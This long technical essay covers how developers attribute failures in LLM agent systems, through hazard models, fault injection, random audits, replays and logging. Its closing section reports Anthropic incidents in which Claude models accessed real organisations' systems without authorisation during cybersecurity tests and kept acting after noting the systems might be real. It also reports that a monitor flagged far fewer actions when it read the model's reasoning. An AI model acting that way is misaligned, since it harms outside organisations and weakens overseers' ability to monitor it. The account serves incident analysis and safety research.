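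Additional information can narrow the range. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded characteristics of each case overcome the problem for two common families of models. For an agent, one such characteristic might be the number of documents it has to search. Agent developers can also remove one of the risks, which is rarely possible in medicine. For example, they can supply the right page in a sample of runs and count how often the planner still fails.

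### Is an agent's hazard constant?

The simplest model for failure times gives each component a constant hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this for whole agents, using tests by the research organization METR on 170 tasks. The length of a task is the time that a human needs for it. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on tasks of length h, its chance on a task of length t is

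S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's probability of success. Ord suggested that a long task consists of many subtasks and fails if any of them fails, which would make the agent a series system.

Under a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. METR's own report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard after a new analysis fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

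S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that these curves cannot establish that the hazard falls, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task.

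| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 20 minutes | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 110 minutes | 47% | 0.05% | 23% |

Another ten minutes reduces the average by about a fifth at first, but by only 7 percent after 100 minutes. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

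Repeated runs of the same tasks can help. In the example, the average probability that two runs of the same ten-minute task both succeed is (0.93² + 0.50²) / 2, or 56 percent. Single runs on tasks twice as long have the same success rate, and the two rates are equal for any mixture of constant hazards. More generally, Zhao showed that the single-run task with the matching success rate is 2^(1/k) times as long. The factor is 4 if k is 0.5 and about 1.4 if k is 2.

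Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the earlier release, the estimates for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, all pointed to a rising hazard. In the later release, the estimates for nine of the ten strongest models did too, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty, and that a short task resembles the first part of a long one. If tasks instead become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, k can exceed 1 without any change in the hazard during a run. So the evidence no longer supports a falling hazard, but the hazard could be constant or rising.

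All of this concerns whole agents, and a component's hazard could behave differently. Variation in task difficulty also creates dependence between components. A hard task can raise the hazards of both the planner and retrieval, so their failures tend to coincide across a mix of tasks even if they are independent within each task. Developers who use failure times should therefore estimate hazards separately for different kinds of task. If they have too little data to do that, the likelihood without failure times is safer.

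### Methods that look for several faults

Model-based diagnosis, which Reiter formalized in 1987, allows for multiple faults. It uses a description of how each component should behave to find conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all have worked correctly given the observations. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that includes at least one member of every conflict.

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer, and its monitor was supposed to block every wrong draft. The draft was wrong, so the planner, retrieval and the tool cannot all have worked, which makes {planner, retrieval, tool} a conflict. The monitor passed the draft, so {monitor} is also a conflict. Taking one component from each conflict gives the diagnoses {planner, monitor}, {retrieval, monitor} and {tool, monitor}. These are the same minimal combinations as before, but derived from one run. As before, the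 method is hardest to apply to the planner in an agent, because the planner's correct behavior is hard to specify.

Barinel, which Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund introduced for conventional software in 2009, doesn't need a description of how the components are connected. It uses a program spectrum, a table of which components were active in each run and whether the run succeeded. The components active in a failed run form a conflict, meaning that at least one of them is faulty. Barinel finds diagnoses, which are sets of faulty components that would explain every failed run, and ranks them with Bayes' rule, allowing for faulty components that sometimes work.

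For example, one failed run used the planner and retrieval, another failed run used the planner and the calculator, and ten successful runs used only the planner. Either the planner is faulty, or retrieval and the calculator both are. If each component has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the explanation with two faults is initially 99 times less probable than the one with a single fault. But if the planner is faulty, it still worked in 10 of its 12 runs. Even with the failure rate that fits best, these results are about 220 times less probable with a faulty planner than with the two other faults. After accounting for the results, the explanation with two faults is therefore slightly more than twice as probable.

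Barinel allows several faults in a system, but it still treats each run as a series that fails whenever any active faulty component misbehaves. It therefore cannot represent a monitor whose misses are harmless when the draft is correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' spectrum method for agents, FAMAS, obtains its table by replaying a task repeatedly, which is expensive and requires a system that developers can run again.

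Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, attribute faults by disturbing a system's inputs. They add fog to a photograph, for example, and check whether each component's output stays within set limits. A component's failure contribution is

FCᵢ = failed tests in which component i broke its limits / all failed tests

Several components can contribute to the same failed test, so these fractions can add up to more than 1. A further step rescales them to sum to 1. But SETA counts a test as failed whenever any component breaks its limits, which makes the system a series by definition. It would record a failure even if a monitor caught the planner's error and the user came to no harm.

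Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on image and text recognition, not on language-model agents. For three image classifiers, its accuracy estimates were within two percentage points of the true values, but it ranked the wrong classifier as the worst, by a very small margin. In a railway vision system, the scores under fog were 0.45 for the object detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the signal classifier. These rescaled scores should add up to 1 but add up to 0.85, so they are hard to interpret as shares. The scores are also correlations, and a classifier can break its limits just because the detector sent it a different part of the picture.

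AgentSoV tries to separate inherited errors from new ones. It borrows a model from factories, where a badly drilled hole at one station can cause trouble at later ones. It divides a run into stages and summarizes each stage's condition as a list of numbers:

conditionₖ = F × conditionₖ₋₁ + B × inputₖ + H × faultₖ + noise

F describes how much of the previous stage's condition carries over, B the effect of the new input, and H how a fault enters. AgentSoV learns F and B from successful runs and uses them to predict what each stage of a failed run should have produced. It then looks for a small number of faults whose effects, carried forward by F, best explain the differences between the predicted and actual outputs. A fault in the tool cannot explain an abnormal page from retrieval, because retrieval ran before the tool.

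Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared AgentSoV with GPT-5.5, which read each whole trace, and with a version of AgentSoV that ignored propagation by setting F to zero. AEGIS is a benchmark of runs with planted errors, often in several agents at once. BFCL consists of tool-calling runs by a single agent.

| Test | Random | GPT-5.5 | AgentSoV, F = 0 | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, exact set of faulty agents | 9.0% | 16.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
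| AEGIS, top-ranked agent is faulty | 44.9% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| BFCL, faulty step | 11.7% | 16.5% | 27.6% | 37.5% |
| Magentic-One, faulty step | 13.6% | 31.5% | 35.9% | 39.3% |

On AEGIS, AgentSoV nearly always ranked a faulty agent first but found the complete set of faulty agents less than half the time. A benchmark that requires naming only one faulty agent would hide this difference. Propagation added almost nothing on AEGIS but helped more on BFCL, where each step follows directly from the one before. The results for BFCL and Magentic-One come from only 103 and 54 failed runs, respectively.

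AgentSoV can also represent an error that a later stage repairs, because F can shrink a fault's effect as well as pass it on. It detected some reduction in abnormality in 75 percent of the known repairs in AEGIS, compared with 66 percent for random scores. When the reduction had to be at least a fifth, the figures were 63 and 25 percent. These figures are detection rates only and don't measure false alarms.

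The model adds up the effects of separate faults, so it cannot fully describe a miss by the monitor, which matters only when the draft is wrong. Developers could instead use AgentSoV to find the errors behind wrong drafts, then separately count how many of those drafts the monitor passed.

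## Designing evaluations that reveal the cause

A masked-cause estimate depends on assumptions about how the diagnoser behaves, and developers can measure much of that behavior. They can investigate a random sample of failures, plant faults in known places, or repeat failed runs with one thing changed. They can also decide in advance what to log, so that fewer failures have masked causes.

### Auditing a random sample

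Flehinger and colleagues' 1998 method uses a two-stage audit. Investigators first make a quick diagnosis of every failure, which leaves some causes masked. They then investigate a small sample of the masked cases definitively, for example by taking a machine apart. The method assumes that the components' hazards stay in fixed proportion to one another, so each component's share of failures is the same early and late in a machine's life. *Parametric Modeling for Survival with Competing Risks and Masked Failure Causes* (2002) instead gives each hazard a specified shape, which lets the shares change with age. If an agent's planner errs more often in long runs, developers could audit short and long runs separately.

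For an agent, the audit has four steps:

1. Run the usual diagnoser on every failure.
2. Use a random number generator to pick a sample of the masked failures.
3. Establish the true cause of every failure in the sample, by the same rule that the diagnoser follows.
4. Apply the proportions in the sample to all the masked failures.

Take the 1,000 failures in which the engineer blamed the planner alone 140 times, retrieval alone 240 times and could not decide in 620 cases. If the developers audit 62 of the 620, they will typically find the planner at fault in 56 and retrieval in six. The planner's estimated share is then

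(140 + 620 × 56/62) / 1,000 = 70 percent

This is the true share, whereas the estimate that assumed symmetry was 37 percent. The margin of error depends on the size of the audit:

| Failures audited | Margin on the planner's share | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7 points | 14 hours |
| 62 | 5 points | 28 hours |
| 124 | 4 points | 57 hours |
| 620 | 3 points | 283 hours |

The times are based on the pace of the Who&When annotators, about 27 minutes per failure. Even auditing all 1,000 failures leaves a margin of error of three percentage points, because those failures are only a sample of the system's behavior.

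Auditing only the failures that are easiest to investigate, or that look most alarming, can bias the estimate of how many failures each component caused. Suppose 100 of the 620 masked failures have a warning in the log, and the planner and retrieval each caused 50 of them. If all 62 audits come from this group, they will attribute about 31 failures to each component, and the planner's estimated share will drop to 45 percent. More audits within the group would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

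They can still give alarming cases extra attention if they sample the rest as well. Say they audit 30 of the 100 failures with a warning and 52 of the 520 without one, and find the planner at fault in 15 and 51. Scaling up each group separately gives

100 × 15/30 + 520 × 51/52 = 560

planner failures among the 620, which is correct. Pooling the 82 audits would give only 499.

Step 3 is the weak point of an audit. An auditor who reads an agent's trace may remain unsure what caused the failure, whereas an autopsy usually settles a cause of death. Planner errors are probably the hardest to settle. If the auditors cannot decide ten of the 62 cases and split the rest 46 to 6, the planner's share could be from 60 to 70 percent, before accounting for sampling error. Dropping the ten would mean assuming that they resemble the rest.

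Auditors also need to check the test itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends ruling out the grader and the execution environment before blaming the agent, since a correct answer marked wrong is not a failure of any component. Auditing only masked failures leaves the single-suspect reports unchecked, so developers should sample some of those too.

### Planting faults to measure masking

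An audit starts from a report and finds out which component was at fault. Fault injection works in the other direction. Developers put a known fault into a component and see which candidate set the diagnoser reports, which gives a direct estimate of the masking probability Pr(c | j). The procedure is:

1. Choose tasks that the agent solves when nothing is wrong. *SSCBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents on retail and airline tasks, checks this separately for each agent configuration.
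2. Plant a fault in one component, run the task, and keep the run if it fails.
3. Remove all markers of the fault from the trace, as *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does, and give the trace to the diagnoser.
4. Count the candidate sets for each component.

Suppose the developers collect 100 failures from planted planner faults and 100 from planted retrieval faults:

| Planted fault | {planner} | {retrieval} | {planner, retrieval} |
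|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Retrieval | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Every set contains the component with the fault, so the results are consistent with containment (C1), although 100 trials per component cannot rule out an error rate of up to 3 percent. Symmetry (C2) requires the two numbers in the last column to be about equal, but 80 and 20 are much too far apart to be chance. The developers use these masking probabilities to estimate the planner's share of the 1,000 natural failures without labeling any by hand. Putting the probabilities into the likelihood gives a share of 70 percent, with a margin of about four points.

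Injecting faults also helps with components that rarely fail, because a random audit would find few of their failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) argues for injecting faults into the messages between agents, because many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Aegis*, one of the largest collections of planted agent failures, for a different purpose. It contains 9,533 failures from six multi-agent systems and six sets of tasks. The researchers started with successful runs at temperature zero and a fixed random seed, so that chance would be an unlikely explanation for a later failure. A language model then changed a chosen agent's input or replaced its output, using 14 kinds of error that other researchers had found in real runs. The dataset excludes runs that still succeeded. Some runs contain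 errors in several agents, and the label lists all of them. Failure in such a run shows that the combination of errors was harmful, but not that each error was necessary to cause it.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2,000 labelled failures. They took successful runs, corrupted the action at a randomly chosen step, continued the run, and kept it if it failed. They also took runs that had failed naturally and corrected one step at a time until the run succeeded. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) points out that AgenTracer injects faults mainly to create training data, and offers a tool that injects them into an existing system as it runs. Measuring masking requires a tool of this kind, because masking probabilities depend on the particular pipeline and diagnoser.

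Planted faults are useful for this only if the diagnoser treats them like natural ones. If the planted planner faults were so obvious that the diagnoser identified 80 percent of them, the same rate as for retrieval faults, symmetry would seem to hold and the developers would again estimate 37 percent. They could notice the problem here, because these masking probabilities predict about 200 masked failures and there were 620. In a larger pipeline with more unknowns, the mismatch might not be apparent.

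There is good evidence that the difference matters. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in cloud software, notes that a change that stops a service from starting tests something very different from a small defect that lets the service run and spread bad data. In agents, the small defects are hard to attribute. Training results also support this. After training on AEGIS, a 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score for naming the faulty agents rose from 36 to 77 on planted failures of the same kind, but only from 50 to 51 on Who&When. (F1 penalizes both missed and wrongly accused agents.) With longer training, results on AEGIS kept improving while results on Who&When got worse, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the model learning the style of the synthetic errors. A second training method raised the score less on AEGIS (14 points) but more on Who&When (about five).

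The two datasets contain different types of task, which could explain part of this. To address that problem, Xu and Gao used 468 failures from one broad type of agent task, 148 of them planted. A classifier that looked only at the words of each step found 64 percent of the planted errors, while one that looked only at the structure of the run found 45 percent. On natural errors, the word-based classifier found 58 percent and the structure-based one found 63 percent. So the wording of planted errors helps reveal them even within one type of task. A small random audit can supply natural failures to check masking probabilities measured with planted errors.

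### Replaying a failed run with one change

A replay restores a failed run at a chosen step, changes something, and lets the system continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attribution requires a replay, because a finished transcript doesn't show whether an event caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. Several methods define the decisive error by the effect of correcting it, but have a language model predict that effect instead of making the correction and running the system.

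In principle, replays could separate the three explanations of the population run. Suppose that 20 percent of replays succeed by luck while the error remains, and 60 percent succeed once it is gone. The expected success rates are:

| Replay | Wrong year searched | Wrong page returned | Wrong line copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original actions | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Correct query supplied | 60% | 20% | 20% |
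| Correct page supplied | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Correct figure supplied | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Supplying the correct page makes the run succeed even if the planner's query caused the failure, so a successful repair does not by itself show where the failure began. To locate the origin, developers have to find the earliest correction that raises the success rate.

A failed run can succeed when it is re-run without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which unguided re-runs repaired 6.9 percent of failures, and Huang and colleagues' restarts of Magentic-One showed that the rate can be far higher for other systems. *ReplayRCA* therefore pairs each changed action with a replay of the original action, which *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls a placebo. Only the difference between the two results is evidence that the correction helped.

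One successful replay proves little. Under the rates above, a useless correction "works" once in five attempts, and a real one fails twice in five. Rules based on three attempts are not much better:

| Rule for accepting a correction | Accepts a useless one (20%) | Accepts a real one (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 20% | 60% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 49% | 94% |
| At least two of three succeed | 10% | 65% |

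To see how many repeats it takes to separate two success rates p₁ and p₂, let p̄ be their average. For a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the standard approximation for the number of runs in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing success rates of 20 and 60 percent takes about 23 runs in each group, or 46 in total. If many earlier replays have already established the 20 percent baseline, ten corrected runs are enough, and five or more successes count as evidence that the correction works. Smaller differences require many more runs. Distinguishing 40 from 60 percent takes about 97 in each group.

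Testing all four rows of the population example by replay would therefore take about 92 runs per failure, so settling an audit of 62 such failures would take about 5,700 runs. That may still cost less than 28 hours of an expert's time if the runs are short, but it is impractical if each run takes hours.

AgenTracer's replays show what can go wrong with fewer. For each failed run, a language model that knew the right answer proposed a correction at the first step, then the second, and so on. Each correction got one re-run, and the first success determined the label. Suppose the real error is at step 10 and each re-run has a 7 percent chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that one of the nine earlier steps gets the blame is

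1 − 0.93⁹ = 48 percent

Labels from this procedure will therefore tend to fall too early in the run, unless the system is close to deterministic.

### What the replay methods recovered

DoVer divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, guesses what went wrong in each, edits a plan or an instruction, and replays the attempt three times. The replays succeeded 18 percent of the time on the harder web tasks, 28 percent on easier ones and 49 percent on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues also judged whether each guess was right. Across the 234 attempts at web tasks, they confirmed 21 percent of the guesses, partly confirmed 7 percent and refuted 20 percent. The remaining 53 percent were inconclusive, often because the agent did not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, which it had no tool to do. After the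 researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases. An audit that relied on such replays and dropped the inconclusive ones would lose the failures caused by missing abilities, and so understate the share of failures due to the components that lack them.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three corrections at each step and counts the step as a cause if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43 percent. On its two web-search benchmarks, however, a language model predicted the outcome of each correction, and the system was not re-run. A manual check of 30 repairs from each benchmark found that 91 and 86 percent were genuine. The prompts also contained the reference answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. On SealQA Hard, the more difficult of the two benchmarks for CausalFlow,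 the method repaired 22 percent of failures. Removing the reference answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points, so many of those repairs may have come from the answer and not from finding the faulty step.

A method can also be good at repairing runs without locating their faults. On a set of programming problems, a simpler method that rewrote the whole solution repaired 80 percent of its failures, compared with 41 percent for CausalFlow, but a complete rewrite does not show which step was wrong.

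Replay can also improve attribution. It added about 20 percentage points in the workflow study by Ma, Wang and colleagues, but in Chen and colleagues' study, re-execution raised accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent for steps and from 65.9 to 66.7 percent for components. One possible reason is that the workflow labels mark the earliest decisive error, which is what a replay tests, while Chen and colleagues' labels mark the point where failure became inevitable.

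All of this depends on restoring the run accurately. If a website has changed since the failure, every repeat has the same bias, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging more samples cannot generally remove it. Developers can avoid part of the problem by saving the tools' original responses and reusing them up to the point where they alter the run.

Less demanding substitutes answer narrower questions. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits what the model sees at that point, and compares samples of its next action. This can show that the edit improves the decision, but not that the run would have succeeded. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action from the same model at one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, so it would detect no shift for a planner that always makes the same mistake. *Automatic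 Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fits a causal model to the logs and uses it to simulate corrections. Its step accuracy reached 36 percent, but the accuracy of the simulated corrections depends on the fitted model.

### Choosing what to log

The developers could not have applied the replay test to the original population run because that run's log contained neither the search query nor the page. Chen and colleagues' traces offer a good template. They record the task and the system's configuration and design. For each step, they also record the component, its complete input, its output, and the name, arguments, result and status of any tool call. To allow replay, DoVer also saves the state at each step, including earlier messages and browsing history.

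A developer who cannot keep everything should choose the fields that separate components from one another. For the research assistant, these would be:

| Field | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Search query as sent | A planner error from a retrieval error |
| Page as returned, with its date | A retrieval error from a later misreading |
| Full prompt of each model call | An inherited error from a new one |
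| Monitor's input and reason | A missed check from a check that lacked the evidence |
| Model version, settings and saved state | A repeatable fault from chance, by replay |

Logging more detail does not help if the candidate sets stay the same. For example, a precise timestamp for every step would make the log longer but still leave {planner, retrieval} as the candidate set. Before deployment, developers can list the candidate sets that a proposed log would produce and check that the resulting matrix has full column rank, which is the condition for distinguishing each cause's share of failures.

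If privacy or storage limits rule out full logs for every run, the software can keep them for a random sample. Suppose the assistant runs 10,000 times a month, a tenth of the runs fail, and the software keeps full logs for a random tenth of all runs. That yields about 100 fully recorded failures, enough to estimate a 70 percent share of failures to within about nine percentage points. The software has to select the runs before they start. If it keeps full logs only when a tool raises an error, retrieval's failures will be better documented than the planner's, which again breaks the symmetry between them.

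Logging can also change the system under study. CausalFlow requires agents to write out their work as typed steps with explicit dependencies. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the agent's initial accuracy from 88 to 75 percent. Recording messages as they pass between components, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this loss of accuracy.

### Reporting the results

Accuracy is a poor summary of how well a diagnoser performs when it can name more than one component. For example, two diagnosers might examine the same 100 failures. Diagnoser A always names one component and is right 70 times. Diagnoser B names one component in 60 cases and is right in 57 of them. In the other 40 cases it names two components, and the cause is always one of the two.

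| | Diagnoser A | Diagnoser B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the cause alone | 70% | 57% |
| Set contains the cause | 70% | 97% |
| Average set size | 1.0 | 1.4 |

B is less accurate, but it violates containment in 3 percent of failures rather than 30 percent, so its reports are much better for estimating cause shares. Coverage, in the second row, means little without the set size.

An average can hide poor coverage for one component. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an example from systems where agents see one another's answers. When the other agents all agreed on a wrong answer, coverage on low-confidence items fell from 87 to 47 percent, while the average that a developer would monitor was still 76 percent. Evaluators should therefore report coverage separately for each component. They should also report how often the diagnoser abstained when it had enough evidence and how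 often it named a cause without enough evidence.

A diagnoser can also be right by luck. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, planted faults in data pipelines and recorded which tables, logs and other objects an agent inspected before it named the cause. In one case, a dashboard showed revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an exchange rate several steps earlier was out of date. An agent that names the exchange-rate table after reading only the dashboard and a build log is correct without having established the cause. Seven commercial models found the cause 48 percent of the time on average, and for the average model, 18 percent of the correct answers came after it had inspected less than half of the relevant evidence. The measure counts only one path of evidence per fault, so some of these answers may have had other support.

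Evaluations should report results on planted and natural failures separately, because the mix of the two can determine which method ranks first. In one mixed benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, 66.3 percent of the failures were planted. If that share had been below 63.0 percent, a different method would have been the most accurate.

Evaluations need a category for failures that cannot be traced to a single step or component. In the airline and retail runs of *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, only 39 of 257 failures had a step after which the correct actions could no longer save the task. In most of the others, the agent omitted something it should have done. A form that requires one faulty step would still assign each of these omissions to a component. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, replays failures while varying the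 model, the instructions and the tools separately, and labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when the replays do not isolate the cause.

A report on replays needs to include the number of repeats, the success rate without a correction, the share of inconclusive cases, and whether the system actually ran or a model predicted the outcome. A report on cause shares needs to include the rule for assigning causes, the interval around each share, and the source of the masking probabilities. For example, a report on the 1,000 failures might attribute 70 percent (65 to 75) to the planner and 30 percent (25 to 35) to retrieval, counting the earliest decisive error as the cause. It would also note that the engineer named one suspect in 38 percent of cases and two in 62 percent, that the estimate uses a random audit of 62 masked failures, and that nobody has yet audited the 380 single-suspect reports.

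## Naming a cause in a single incident

An investigator of a single incident can take each suspected cause's share of past failures as its starting probability, then raise or lower that probability based on evidence from the incident.

### From a record to a probability

In the 620 masked failures, the engineer could not tell whether the planner or retrieval was at fault. The planner caused about 560 of them and retrieval about 60. If another such failure occurs, the probability that the planner caused it is about 0.90 before anyone investigates further.

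Suppose the investigator then learns that other searches in the same hour also returned wrong pages. Say this is true of 60 percent of the masked failures that retrieval causes, but of only 4 percent of those that the planner causes, where it is a coincidence. Among the 620 failures, that would be about 36 retrieval failures and 22 planner failures, so the probability that the planner was at fault drops to 22 / 58, or 0.38. The same calculation in odds is

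odds on the planner = 560/60 × 0.04/0.60 = 0.62

The first fraction comes from past failures and the second from the evidence in this case, which favors retrieval by 15 to 1.

Now suppose the assistant shows an outside user a figure from a confidential report. The planner is supposed to attach the user's access level to each query, and retrieval is supposed to return only documents at that level. The log records neither the query nor the level, so the candidate set is again {planner, retrieval}. But all 1,000 past failures were wrong answers, not leaks. A planner that often writes poor queries may still attach access levels correctly, so 0.90 is not a reasonable starting point.

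If nothing favors either component, the investigator might start from 0.5. If there have been three earlier leaks and retrieval caused all of them, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case for each suspect, gives retrieval (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.8, and the planner 0.2. The starting point matters less as the evidence gets stronger:

| Planner's starting probability | After evidence of 15 to 1 for retrieval | After evidence of 1,000 to 1 for retrieval |
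|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

A saved copy of the query with the correct access level could be evidence of the stronger kind. For a rare incident, finding such a record is more useful than debating the starting probability. The investigator should also report the strength of the evidence separately, so that readers who prefer a different starting probability can use it.

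A new kind of incident may also have a cause that nobody has listed. A cause that never appeared in 1,000 failures could still account for up to 0.3 percent of all failures, at the 95 percent confidence level. If leaks also make up only 0.3 percent of failures, that cause could account for all of them.

Blaming the planner because it is usually at fault adds no information about the incident, and the reasoning becomes circular if the verdict goes back into the record. If engineers logged all 620 masked failures as planner failures, the next investigator would start out nearly certain that the planner was at fault, without any new evidence. Engineers should leave such a case masked in the record and count a cause as known only when evidence from the case itself establishes it.

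### An order of work

The first step is to save the state of the run, because logs expire and a later replay depends on them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic then kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default.

Next, the investigator should check that a failure really happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates two questions about a grader: whether it ran properly on the intended output, and whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable. The rules may also have changed since the run. *CARE*, the system for improving customer-service agents, judges each conversation by the policy in force at the time, so an agent is not blamed for breaking a later rule.

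It makes sense to check the environment and configuration before the agent, because a fault there can spoil every later test, since a replay in a broken environment repeats the fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, also found that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. Because "many" is not a rate, this finding is a reason to check the environment and configuration, but not to assume they are at fault.

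In *CARE*, this separation determines what the model trains on. Only failures that the attribution stage traces to the model go into training, while faults in tools, written procedures or the surrounding software go to the people who maintain them. A wrong attribution could therefore train the model to compensate for a broken tool. Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent, which is encouraging for the whole process. However, the drop does not show how often the attributions were right, and neither do the ablation experiments, which varied only how the model learned from its repairs.

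The investigator can then list the suspects and what would clear each one. For the leak, the list might be:

| Suspect | What would clear it |
|---|---|
| The alert | The report was confidential on the day of the leak |
| Document settings | The index labelled the report as internal |
| Planner | The saved query has the correct access level |
| Retrieval | Every document it returned matched the level in the query |
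| Monitor | Its instructions did not cover confidential material |

The monitor cannot be the origin, but it belongs on the list because a better check might prevent the next leak.

The final report needs to allow for more than one cause. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) provides for a primary cause, secondary causes and a confidence value. The tool estimates its confidence in each component's score from how closely fixed rules, a text-similarity measure and model judges agree. Checks based on the same incomplete trace can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is not the probability that they are right.

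"Several causes" and "unknown" are also different findings, although *CARE* combines them in one label. If the planner attached the wrong level and the document also had the wrong label, the developers have two things to repair. If they cannot tell which of the two happened, they need more evidence before repairing anything.

### The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In one case, investigators found a fault in the environment and then continued investigating. The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not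 specify which systems were part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often described the real systems as simulated. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm whose test environment it was using.

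In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and revised this view. The company still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but now identified the models' behavior as a second failure, which its pre-release testing had missed. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

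Most of the new evidence came from replays. Researchers replayed one decision by Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that most concerned the company, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the stronger signs, but it continued to act outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time in both conditions. An unambiguous notice that the system was real stopped its original course of action.

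The same configuration error exposed a different fault in Claude Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It acted against the target in 69 percent of unmodified replays and in 67 percent of replays with an extra sign that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

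These replays are better evidence than the models' explanations, but they have limits. They began partway through runs that already contained harmful actions, and in the longer ones a model simulated the tools' replies. Language models also did much of the grading. Anthropic is therefore more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each tool result from the incident on its own, they classified 79 percent as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly did so for about 1 percent. Context probably biased its reading, but the comparison is harder to interpret because the copies were asked directly, while the model often did not address the question at all.

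The investigation also showed that one run reveals little about a model's general behavior. In July, the company was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5 or 6 percent of the time.

A suspected component's own account can also mislead a diagnoser that reads it. One of the company's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. Investigators who use a language model as a diagnoser could run it with and without that kind of reasoning and compare the results.

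Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated. They would also not have happened if the models had stopped at the first clear sign that the systems were real, so both faults were necessary. The cause is the configuration error under the earliest-decisive-error rule, but the models' behavior under the rule based on the last chance of recovery.

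A separate incident suggests that the configuration error does not fully explain that behavior. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The two tests differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

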